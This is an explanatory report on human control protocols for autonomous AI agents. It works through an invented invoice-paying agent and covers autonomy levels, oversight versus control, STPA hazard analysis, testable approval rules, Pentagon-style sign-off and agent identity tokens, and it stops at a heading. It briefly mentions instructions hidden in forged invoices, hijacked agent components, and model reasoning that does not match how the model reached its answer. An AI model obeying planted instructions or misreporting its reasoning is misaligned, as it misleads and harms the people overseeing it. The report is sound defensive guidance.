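# Protocols for human control of autonomous AI systems and liability for their actions

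## What a protocol for an autonomous system is, and who is bound by it

An autonomous AI system, or agent, plans and takes actions over several steps without a person choosing each one. For example, an agent might open a supplier's invoice, look up the order, decide that the two match and pay the bill. A chatbot that drafts an email to the supplier is not an agent in this sense, because a person reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Organisations now use agents in accounting, software, customer service and transport, often with little supervision. A protocol is the written set of technical rules and human procedures that specifies what such a system may do, who supervises it and what happens when it fails.

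There is no agreed line between ordinary software and an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and works from common features, namely some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and added case studies in May (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to choose 30 products for a survey. An agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own (a tool is software through which the model acts on another system), change things as well as read them, and handle loosely worded goals across many kinds of task. The index left out single-purpose agents to keep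 the survey small. Range of tasks is irrelevant to a protocol, because an agent that only pays invoices can still lose a lot of money.

### An agent that pays invoices

The figures in this example are invented. A company's agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day. Of these, 980 are small and average €350, and 20 are large and average €7,500. The agent gets 0.5% of its payments wrong, for example by paying the wrong supplier or paying the same bill twice. For simplicity, we assume that errors are equally likely on small and large invoices, and that the full amount of each wrong payment counts as an error.

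| | Invoices a day | Average | Value a day | Wrong payments a day | Value of wrong payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 980 | €350 | €343,000 | 4.9 | €1,715 |
| Large | 20 | €7,500 | €150,000 | 0.1 | €750 |
| All | 1,000 | €493 | €493,000 | 5.0 | €2,465 |

The large invoices make up 2% of the payments and 30% of the money. About five small payments go wrong each day, and about one large payment goes wrong every ten working days. Over a year of 250 working days, that is 1,250 wrong payments worth roughly €616,000. Some of the money would come back, since an honest supplier returns a double payment, but usually somebody has to notice the mistake first.

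### What the agent may do, and how freely it decides

IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent is permitted to take, which depends on its tools, the systems those tools reach, and whether it can write data or only read it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how much a person takes part. The company might limit its agent's action-space by letting it read invoices and pay suppliers already on the books, while keeping it away from the file of suppliers' bank details. It would also set the agent's autonomy by having it either follow a fixed checklist or work out for itself what to do when an invoice and an order don't match.

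An organisation can increase an agent's reach without increasing its autonomy, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback with one that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background with no user watching. The calculator agent has less reach but more autonomy. The World Economic Forum (2025) makes the same point with a robot vacuum cleaner, which has low authority, medium autonomy and a simple environment, so it needs far less scrutiny than a personal assistant that acts across a user's accounts.

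Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the invoice example, a clerk who picks each invoice and asks the agent for help with it is an operator. A clerk who hears only about payments above a set amount is an approver, and one who only follows the list of payments is an observer. Business products often leave the user with a role close to observer. Staufer and colleagues found that some of these products, once in service, start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and run without anyone taking part.

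Capability, meaning how well the agent performs, is another separate matter. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from staff at ExxonMobil, starts from the way firms treat employees. A clerk may be able to judge a €7,500 invoice and still need a signature. The framework rates an agent's capability on five levels, and the rating sets the highest level of autonomy the firm may consider. Reviewers then judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the likely impact, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions and who answers for them. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level of autonomy, where a person starts every task, the application goes back for redesign.

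Feng and colleagues would not accept that ceiling as it stands. They allow a weak agent to run alone on a simple, well-defined task, whereas the ExxonMobil table ties the least capable systems to constant human operation. Fuel-injection controllers, which are very simple and run too fast for anyone to supervise, suggest that Feng and colleagues are right on this point. The ExxonMobil scale also widens the scope of the agent's work at each step up in autonomy, so a single number combines two decisions that a protocol does better to record separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a company cannot choose either setting from a test score.

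### Protocols and communication protocols

A communication protocol is a software standard by which agents exchange messages with tools or other agents. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another. Staufer and colleagues found support for the Model Context Protocol in 20 of their 30 products and for Agent2Agent in six. The word "protocol" can be confusing because it also refers to procedures. IMDA lists "protocols" in the software sense among the parts of an agent, and a few pages later recommends "SOPs and protocols" (standard operating procedures) for making an agent's work consistent.

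In the invoice example, the communication protocol carries a well-formed request for €7,500 from the agent to the bank's software. The control protocol settles whether the agent may send that request, who is told about it and what the company does if the money is misdirected. The two overlap somewhat, because developers have been building authorisation standards into the Model Context Protocol so that a tool can check what a caller has permission to do, but somebody still has to choose the permissions. The control protocol should also name the outside tools the agent may connect to, since IMDA warns that an untrusted server using the Model Context Protocol can carry code that steals the user's data.

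Few published documents use "protocol" for the whole arrangement. The nearest equivalent is probably the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* playbook proposes for each agent deployment. The profile combines delegation policy, system design and operational oversight in one instrument.

### Control and oversight

Control is the power to start, limit, change or stop what a system does. Oversight is watching and reviewing what it does, with or without stepping in. Laws and standards often treat the two as the same. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them with definitions from research on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight is "overseeing or monitoring others' activities and not doing things directly".

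The invoice company can have control without oversight, or oversight without control. Suppose its bank refuses any transfer by the agent above €10,000, and nobody reads the payment log. The company has some control because the cap limits what the agent can do, but it has no oversight. The agent still makes five wrong payments on an average day, nearly all of them far below the cap, and the company learns of them only when a supplier complains. Now suppose there is no cap, and an accountant reads the whole log each morning but has no authority to pause the agent or block a payment. The company then has oversight without control. The accountant may find every error but can't prevent another €2,465 in wrong payments the next day.

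Manheim and Homewood then make their own distinction between control and oversight, based on timing and level in the organisation. In their account, control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. A bank that detects a fraudulent transfer and reverses it is exercising remedial oversight. Oversight meant to prevent harm requires some means of control.

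Their distinction between oversight and control is harder to apply than the boardroom definitions. In their example, a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line counts as oversight if the inspector and the line are treated as separate systems, and as part of a control loop if they are treated as one. They accept that management decides which description to use. A test based on power avoids this problem by having the accountant try to stop a payment and checking whether the payment stops. The test does not settle what else a person needs, such as time and knowledge, for that power to be meaningful.

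Staufer and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 30 agents on the market. They found no documented way to stop four of them, and no monitoring of use for 12 beyond, at most, a notice that the user had reached a limit. They did not test the agents, so some may have controls that the documentation omits.

### Where the idea came from

Long before language models existed, industrial engineers had to control machines that no one could supervise second by second. They put robots in safety cages and limited the altitude, speed and weather in which autopilots could operate. In *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019), the safety engineer John McDermid sets out the options for controlling such machines. A person can override the machine, given enough time, knowledge and skill. If events move too fast, an automatic off switch can act instead, as when a stock market suspends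 trading in a share whose price leaves a set range. Machines that are dangerous to switch off must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. When nobody can intervene during operation, humans exercise control earlier, when they decide to let the machine run. Stopping the invoice agent carries little risk, because it mostly means that some bills go out late.

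Car makers grade automated driving by levels, which, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), depend on how bounded the environment is, who handles the advanced driving tasks and how much a human serves as a fallback. A protocol for an office agent has to cover much the same points.

The debate on autonomous weapons supplied a warning about token human involvement. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing by Roff and Richard Moyes for delegates to a United Nations meeting, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The same is true of a clerk who clicks "approve" on a thousand payments a day.

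The phrase "technical and organisational measures" comes from data protection law. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive required organisations to take such measures to protect personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation kept the wording, and the EU's AI Act applies it to organisations that use high-risk AI systems. These laws place the duty on the organisation, and the phrase covers both software and working procedures, as a protocol does. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), uses the similar phrase "technical and non-technical measures" and holds humans ultimately accountable.

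### The parties

IMDA's chain of responsibility extends from the model developer to the end user. A protocol must also account for those who supervise the agent, check it, insure it or are harmed by its errors.

| Party | Part in the invoice example | What it can know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model inside the agent | How it trained and tested the model; little about this company's use of it | The model's behaviour, its versions and access to it |
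| Agent provider | Sells the software that turns the model into an agent | The design, and faults that many customers report; only part of each customer's set-up | Built-in limits, logs and stop controls |
| Tool provider | Runs the link to the bank or the accounts | The requests that reach its tool, seldom the reasons for them | Which requests the tool accepts |
| Deployer | The company that puts the agent to work | Its own orders, suppliers, staff and losses; not the inside of the model | The agent's access, limits and checkpoints, and whether to use it at all |
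| Overseer | The clerk who approves, monitors or stops payments | What the screen shows, plus whatever the clerk can check elsewhere | Single payments or the running agent, if the deployer grants that power |
| User | The employee who sends invoices to the agent | The request and its result | The request, and whether to report an error |
| Injured third party | The supplier whose money went to someone else | That the money is missing; perhaps not that an agent was involved | Almost nothing beforehand; it can complain or claim afterwards |
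| Auditor | Examines whether the company follows its protocol | What the records and contracts open to it | Nothing directly; its findings press others to act |
| Insurer | Covers part of the losses | What the company declares, and past claims | The price, conditions and exclusions of cover |

One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent, and it can see the setting in which the agent runs. Most deployers buy from a longer chain of suppliers. Staufer and colleagues studied Breeze, which customers of the software company HubSpot use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, so neither has a full view of the agent they made together.

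Outsiders see even less. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 products and found none in 135 of 240 entries. For 25 products, the developers disclosed no internal safety results. They may have run tests they did not publish, but an auditor or insurer cannot use those results unless a contract grants access to them. Suppliers and customers may not even know they are dealing with a machine, because 21 of the products had no documented practice of disclosing it by default.

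The deployer writes the protocol and can bind its own overseers and users to it through their employment. The protocol binds the agent provider and the tool provider only as far as their contracts repeat it, and a model developer that sells to everyone on standard terms may accept none of it. The injured supplier is not bound because it never agreed to the protocol. Auditors and insurers can hold the deployer to the protocol without being bound by it themselves. The law also gives each party duties that no protocol can cancel. The agent has no duties, but software limits constrain it more reliably than rules that exist only in its written instructions.

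It makes sense, then, to give each task to the party that can carry it out. The companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), does this for least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. It has agent developers tie permissions to the current task, deployers decide which further actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms supply an isolated environment for the agent to run in. Where an outside product lacks a feature the protocol depends on, IMDA advises the deployer to consider another product, build its own or give the agent a smaller job. The invoice company could face that choice over something as basic as a stop button, since some business platforms only let a deployer halt every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

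## Writing the protocol: its contents, the system's limits and testable requirements

The deployer has to write a protocol for a system it only partly controls, so it helps to begin with a list of subjects to cover. The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus provides one as ten principles. It takes known hazards of agents from cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and research papers, matches each hazard to a principle, and describes how developers and cloud companies apply that principle. Much of its evidence is the companies' own documentation, so a practice may look mature because many firms describe it, even if nobody has shown that it works.

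### What a complete protocol contains

The table pairs each principle with a clause for the invoice agent. The maturity ratings are a rough reading of the companion report, which does not grade the principles on a scale.

| Principle | What it requires | Clause for the invoice agent | Maturity of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the current task needs, with fresh authorisation for anything more | The agent reads invoices and orders and sends payments. It cannot edit suppliers' bank details | High: regulators and developers largely agree, and tools exist |
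| Traceable identity | A unique identifier and time-limited credentials that link each action to an agent and to whoever authorised it | The agent has its own login at the bank, separate from any clerk's | Fairly high: cloud platforms offer it, but agents that exist only briefly are hard to identify |
| Auditability | Automatic, tamper-evident records from which someone can reconstruct what the agent did | Each payment record holds the invoice, the order, the agent's tool calls and the result | Fairly high: laws and standards in several countries call for logs |
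| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria that fit the agent's autonomy and setting | The agent goes live only after a trial on past invoices with a pass mark | Medium: methods for testing whole agents are still developing |
| Adversarial resilience | The capacity to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | The trial includes forged invoices with instructions hidden in the text | Fairly low: defences that stop known attacks can fail against new ones |
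| Multi-agent stability | Limits on failures that arise between agents, such as loops and cascades | After three corrected versions of one invoice from a supplier's billing agent, a clerk takes over | Low: this is among the newest of the ten |
| Runtime assurance | Continuous checks, independent of the agent, that it still behaves as it did when approved | A separate program compares each day's payments with the usual pattern | Medium: vendors offer parts of it |
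| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent, and it cannot tamper with the means of doing so | The pause switch sits in the bank connection, outside the agent | High agreement on stopping; reversal is less developed |
| Legibility | An account of the agent's plans and choices that people can understand | The clerk's screen shows which order the agent matched to the invoice, and on what grounds | Well established in law, weak in technique |
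| Human oversight | Human decisions at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility | A clerk approves every large payment | Widely built, but people who see many requests start approving them unread |

Some principles have been written into rules that current engineering can't reliably satisfy. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, and standards bodies elsewhere ask for something similar. But Anthropic's researchers have found that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer. If a protocol requires the agent to explain each payment, the explanation may therefore be wrong. It is safer to show the clerk the order and the invoice side by side first, and the explanation second.

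The company should rely most on the principles that are well established in practice. Nobody can guarantee that the agent will ignore instructions hidden in a forged invoice, but an IT department can routinely block its access to the file of bank details. If the protocol relies on that access limit, an agent that accepts the forged invoice as genuine still cannot change the supplier's account.

The companion report has some acknowledged gaps. It does not cover retirement, which for the invoice agent means revoking its bank login, cancelling payments it has scheduled and keeping its records. It also leaves out agents that work exactly as built and still pursue the wrong goal. A complete protocol should also state what the agent is for and which jobs are out of bounds, list the model version and every connected tool, name an owner, and specify who may change the document.

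### Whether to deploy, and within what limits

Before writing these clauses in detail, the company should decide whether to give an agent the job at all. IMDA's framework for agentic AI treats this as a question of risk. Factors that affect the impact of a mistake include how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Factors that affect the likelihood of a mistake include how freely the agent decides and how complex the task is. The law publisher Conventus Law, in *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises organisations to check both existing and planned deployments against these factors.

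The version of IMDA's framework to use is the update of 20 May 2026. The law firm Rahmat Lim still presented it as the new text on 30 July in *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Baker McKenzie, the update adds material on multi-agent systems, agents bought from third parties, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong).

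Write access and reversibility do most of the work in the invoice example. The company could set up the agent in four ways.

| Set-up | What the agent can write | Can the company undo a mistake? | Likely cost of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a payment list and a clerk releases it | Only the draft | Yes, by deleting a line | A little of the clerk's time, if the clerk notices |
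| The agent schedules payments that leave the next morning | Payment orders | Yes, until the next morning | Nothing, or the full amount if nobody looks in time |
| The agent sends instant payments | Payment orders | Only if the recipient returns the money | €350 on average for a small invoice, €7,500 for a large one |
| The agent also edits suppliers' bank details | Payment orders and the supplier file | The file, yes; payments already sent, only if the recipient returns them | Every payment to that supplier until somebody notices |

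Editing bank details is dangerous because one mistake affects every later payment. If a supplier sends four large invoices a month totalling €30,000, one wrong account number misdirects that amount every month until someone corrects it. Read-only access is safer, but an agent that can read confidential prices and send emails can leak the prices, and nobody can reverse a leak.

Reversibility can change the decision even when the agent's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the agent would save €300,000 a year in staff time but make roughly €616,000 a year in wrong payments. If the company recovers 90% of that money, it loses about €62,000 and comes out €238,000 ahead. If it recovers only 30%, it loses about €431,000, and the agent costs €131,000 more than it saves. These figures are invented. They leave out the cost of recovering the money, and they don't subtract the mistakes that clerks would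 have made on the same invoices, as a real comparison should.

The company should look at the worst outcomes before it compares costs, because an average can hide a loss it could not survive. It should rule out any action whose worst result it could neither afford nor repair, and reject the agent if the job requires such an action. For the invoice agent, reasonable limits might be to pay only existing suppliers, pay no more than €10,000 at a time and €600,000 a day, and send every payment the next morning. Known suppliers are more likely to return a double payment, and the overnight delay gives a clerk time to cancel, provided someone is assigned to check the list before morning. A fixed checklist would also make errors less likely, but the agent would have to pass more invoices to a person.

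### Finding the dangerous actions with STPA

These limits restrict what the agent can do, but they don't identify the situations in which a permitted action goes wrong. Safety engineers can identify them using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Many older methods focus on component failures, while STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks, such as a crew flying a working aircraft into a mountain.

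The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything of value that the people involved are unwilling to lose. The invoice company might list three:

- L-1: money that the company does not get back
- L-2: a supplier's willingness to deliver
- L-3: confidential supplier data

A loss should not mention a part of the system or a cause. "The agent misreads an invoice" therefore doesn't belong on the list.

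The next task is to identify hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and it has to be something the company can do something about. The brackets link each hazard to its losses:

- H-1: The payment system sends money to an account that does not belong to the supplier [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The payment system pays more than the company owes [L-1].
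- H-3: The payment system leaves a bill unpaid after its due date [L-2].
- H-4: The payment system reveals supplier data to an outsider [L-3].

An honest supplier usually returns a double payment, but a firm that goes bankrupt the next day may not. The company can't control which happens, so it treats the double payment as the hazard in both cases. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards at this level and warn against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

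Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. H-1 becomes "the payment system must send money only to accounts that belong to the supplier". Other constraints cover what happens after a hazard occurs, for example "if the payment system has paid more than the company owes, the company must detect this and recover the money". Neither constraint includes a solution, because choosing one this early could mean overlooking a better one.

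The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram with each controller above what it controls. Commands run down and feedback runs up. In the invoice company, a finance manager sets limits for the clerk and the agent, the clerk approves payments or pauses the agent, and the agent sends payment orders to the bank. Each controller acts on a picture of the situation, which the handbook calls a process model. The agent's picture includes which invoices the company has already paid, and the clerk's picture depends largely on what the screen shows.

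Drawing the diagram can expose missing feedback. The bank's confirmation shows that a transfer went through, but not that the company owed the money. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the first sign may be a complaint from the right one several weeks later. The company might therefore compare its payments with suppliers' own account statements every week.

Using the diagram, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would cause a hazard. A hazard can arise when the controller fails to give the command, gives it, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table shows this analysis for one of the agent's commands and one of the clerk's.

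| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a payment | The agent does not pay an approved bill on its due date [H-3] | The agent pays an invoice that the company has already paid [H-2], or pays into an account that changed since the last payment and that nobody has confirmed [H-1] | The agent pays before the warehouse confirms delivery [H-2] | Does not apply, because a payment is a single act |
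| Clerk pauses the agent | The clerk does not pause the agent while it is paying duplicates [H-2] | The clerk pauses the agent when bills are due and nobody else can pay them [H-3] | The clerk pauses the agent after the day's payments have left [H-1, H-2] | The clerk restarts the agent before anyone has found the fault [H-1, H-2] |

Each entry names a controller, a command and a context. The context matters because a command that was always dangerous would be left out of the design. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brakes must work on landing but must not work during a normal take-off.

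The company may want to delete the entry about changed accounts because a clerk checks them anyway. STPA doesn't permit this. The clerk may be ill or in a hurry, and the company would prefer the agent not to attempt such payments regardless.

The final step is to look for causes, starting with the reasons a controller might give a dangerous command. Suppose the agent orders a payment, the bank makes it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent still lists the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again. The bank and the agent both did what they were supposed to do, but the design didn't account for a lost message. The company therefore adds a constraint that the agent must check the bank's record for that invoice before repeating a payment order, and must hold the payment if it can't check.

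Another cause is a correct command that has no effect. For example, the clerk may press pause while 200 payments are already waiting in a queue at the bank, so the protocol has to require that a pause also holds the queue. Both problems are easy to fix before the agent goes live, but a test that only measured how well the agent reads invoices would miss them.

STPA doesn't estimate how often anything will happen, so the table can include both a daily fault and a once-a-decade fault without distinguishing them by frequency. The company still needs its figures for errors and recoveries to decide what to fix first. STPA also works best when the list of commands is short. An agent that can only pay, hold or refer an invoice has three commands and a table of twelve cells, but one that can run any code on the company's computers has no finite list of commands. This is another reason to apply least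 privilege before starting the analysis.

### Turning a vague rule into requirements

Many protocols contain a sentence such as "a human stays in control". Nobody can test it, because it doesn't specify which human, when, or what happens if that person is unavailable.

The US Defense Department has had a similar problem for years. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the latest revision kept this language from 2012 without resolving its ambiguities. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official described the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been "in the loop". But the directive also covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without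 further action by an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An engineer could not tell from the official's description whether such a weapon complies with the directive.

The American government has defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons and situations. That is a fair reason to use the word in a policy that covers everything from missile defences to drones, but it does not apply to a protocol for one agent in one company.

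A testable requirement specifies the trigger, the person who must act, the time limit, the evidence to keep, and the default if nobody answers. In the examples below, small invoices are under €2,000 and large ones are above that.

| | Large payment | Changed bank account | Suspected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent proposes a payment above €2,000 | The account on the invoice differs from the one last paid | The monitoring program finds two payments for one invoice |
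| Who acts | The duty clerk, or the named deputy | A clerk who did not handle the invoice phones the supplier on a number already on file | The duty clerk decides whether to pause the agent |
| Time limit | Four working hours | Two working days | Ten minutes |
| Evidence | Invoice, order, decision, reason, name and time | Number called, person reached, answer and time | Alarm, decision, time, and any payments that left afterwards |
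| Default | The agent does not pay, and the invoice goes to the finance manager | The agent does not pay, and the purchasing department contacts the supplier | The bank connection closes and holds all queued payments |
| Hazard | H-1, H-2 | H-1 | H-2 |

The company can write a test for each column, which it could not do for the requirement that "a human stays in control". To check the rule on changed accounts, the company puts ten invoices with altered account numbers through a copy of the system and tells the clerks not to respond. The test passes if, after two working days, the agent has paid none of the invoices, the purchasing department has received all ten, and the records are complete.

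The default deserves the most thought, because it determines what happens when staff are away or alarms come in faster than people can answer them. Holding a payment is usually the right choice here, since paying a bill late costs less than paying a thief. Holding still has a drawback, listed in the analysis as H-3, so held invoices go on to someone else.

The time limits also have to match the staff available. The rule on large payments will apply about 20 times a day, which one clerk can probably manage. If the company lowered the threshold to €100, the clerk would face hundreds of requests a day and would stop checking them, even though the rule still required it.

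People can evade precise rules. A fraudster who learns of the €2,000 threshold will send invoices for €1,990. The company can add a trigger based on the total paid to each supplier in a week, but somebody will eventually find another gap. The general sentence is therefore worth keeping at the top of the protocol as a statement of purpose, so that a clerk who sees something odd has grounds to stop a payment that no specific rule covers. The numbers are guesses until a trial has tested them, and the protocol should record who chose each one and why.

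### Who signs off

Someone senior enough to refuse the agent should accept the risk that remains after all this. The US directive on autonomous weapons offers an older model of such a review. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires senior approval twice for autonomous weapons outside a set of exceptions. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in that group.

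The exceptions are mostly defensive. They include operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment rather than people, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits but added a one-page flow chart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to manage the process. Before spending much money on a weapon, officials can use the chart to work out whether it needs senior review.

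The directive's 25 January 2023 version appears to be the latest public text, although its replacement is either overdue or unpublished. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

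The invoice company can copy the two approvals on a smaller scale. Before it buys or builds the agent, the finance director, the head of IT security and a lawyer would review the purpose, the risk factors and the list of hazards. Before the agent starts paying real bills, the head of accounts payable would replace the lawyer, because by then the main concern is whether the clerks can do what the protocol requires. The reviewers should then have the test results and, for a riskier system, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The project manager can present the case but shouldn't be one of its approvers.

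The company should decide which agents need this review based on what they can do. Tan points out that some weapons that can act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous by policy alone. A company could likewise call its agent an "assistant" because a clerk is supposed to click on each payment. If the software can pay without the click, the agent should go to full review.

There is little public evidence on how well the Pentagon's reviews work. DefenseScoop found that the department stayed quiet about them after the 2023 revision. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a review stops or changes a weapon. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that the department's AI projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

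An annual review is also too slow for an agent whose provider may replace the underlying model several times a year. The invoice protocol should list the changes that cancel an approval, such as a new model version, a new tool, a higher payment limit or access to another dataset. Until the reviewers approve the change, the agent either stays on the old version or goes back to drafting payments for a clerk to release.

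## Securing the system: identity, permissions and containment

The reviewers approved an agent that can pay existing suppliers but not edit their bank details. Written instructions alone can't enforce that limit, so the company needs software outside the model that identifies the agent, checks what it may do and blocks everything else.

### Why the agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to start the invoice agent is to give it a clerk's username and password. The bank's records then show everything the agent does as the clerk's work. Because the clerk can approve large payments, the agent can now approve its own large payments. If the company has to cut the agent off in a hurry, it locks the clerk out too.

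People routinely share their logins with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST staff recommend giving each agent its own unique identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the person or system that operates it. The link to a person matters because somebody has to answer for the agent's payments and notice when it is no longer needed. The invoice company might name the head of accounts payable as the agent's owner, and suspend the agent's access if that person leaves and nobody takes over.

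The company also needs a register of its agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies, recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. This would catch a trial agent that somebody forgot to switch off.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent is about to pay an existing supplier's invoice for €1,200. It first authenticates by proving to the company's identity service that it is the registered invoice agent. It uses a cryptographic key that only its own software holds. An ordinary API key, a fixed password that one program uses to call another, is much weaker proof because it works for anyone who has a copy.

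The identity service then issues a token, a short signed message that the agent presents to the bank connection. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0, which lets one party give another limited access without handing over a password. The token for this invoice might contain these terms:

- Holder: the invoice agent, acting for accounts payable
- Action: create one payment
- Payee: supplier 4417, at the account on file
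- Amount: €1,200
- Valid at: the bank connection only
- Expires: after five minutes

Many tokens carry only a broad permission such as "make payments". A newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more specific permissions. For an invoice above €2,000, the identity service would wait for the clerk's approval and then issue a token for exactly the payee and amount the clerk saw.

Before acting, the bank connection verifies the token's signature and expiry time, compares the payment with the terms, and checks whether the clerk has paused the agent or the day's payments have reached €600,000. It can also require the agent to prove that it holds the key tied to the token by the identity service, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. The standard for this proof is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession.

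This check has to happen on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component. Because the agent still relies on the start-up check, the attacker can reach customers' accounts and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

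Finally, the bank connection records the agent, the department it acted for, the token's terms, the payment and the result. The agent has no write access to this record, so it can't alter the evidence even if it malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

Theft of a permanent key can lead to much larger losses than theft of a narrow token. Suppose the bank connection enforces only the daily cap. A thief with a permanent key could send €600,000 a day to any account until the company noticed. With a copy of the token above, the thief could at most pay the right supplier the right amount.

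But a narrow token doesn't help if someone tricks the agent into requesting the wrong payment, so the identity service should check each request against an open order before it issues a token.

### Where login systems fall short

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that agents can act for several people at once and create assistants in the middle of a task. Companies built their login systems for employees, who don't usually do either.

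Suppose the finance manager and a warehouse employee can both ask the invoice agent questions. The agent can read contract prices that the warehouse employee isn't allowed to see. If the agent answers using its own access, the employee can get the prices by asking. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights uses a program with many rights to do what they could not do directly. The usual remedy is to limit each request to what both the agent and the user are allowed to do.

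That remedy does not cover information the agent works out. The warehouse employee may be allowed to see that 1,200 units arrived and that the company paid €30,000 for them, but not the unit price. An agent that combines the two figures reveals a price of €25. Permissions on the separate files can't determine how sensitive the aggregated data is or whether the user may see it, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list both among their open questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

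Another problem is that sub-agents can inherit rights they don't need. If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read a 40-page PDF and the sub-agent inherits its token, a program that only needs to read can also make payments. Each handover should narrow the rights and give them an expiry time. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry the original authorisation along the chain so that rights shrink as agents pass them on. It will still be hard to work out who was responsible. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, warns that one instruction can set off a long chain of actions, each harder to attribute than the one before.

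Many agents have none of these arrangements because they run on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account. NIST staff accept that this will continue and suggest putting such agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. Even modern systems may not yet be able to express the permissions companies want. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that agents and their users expect detailed results from identity systems that are still maturing.

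### What NIST has published

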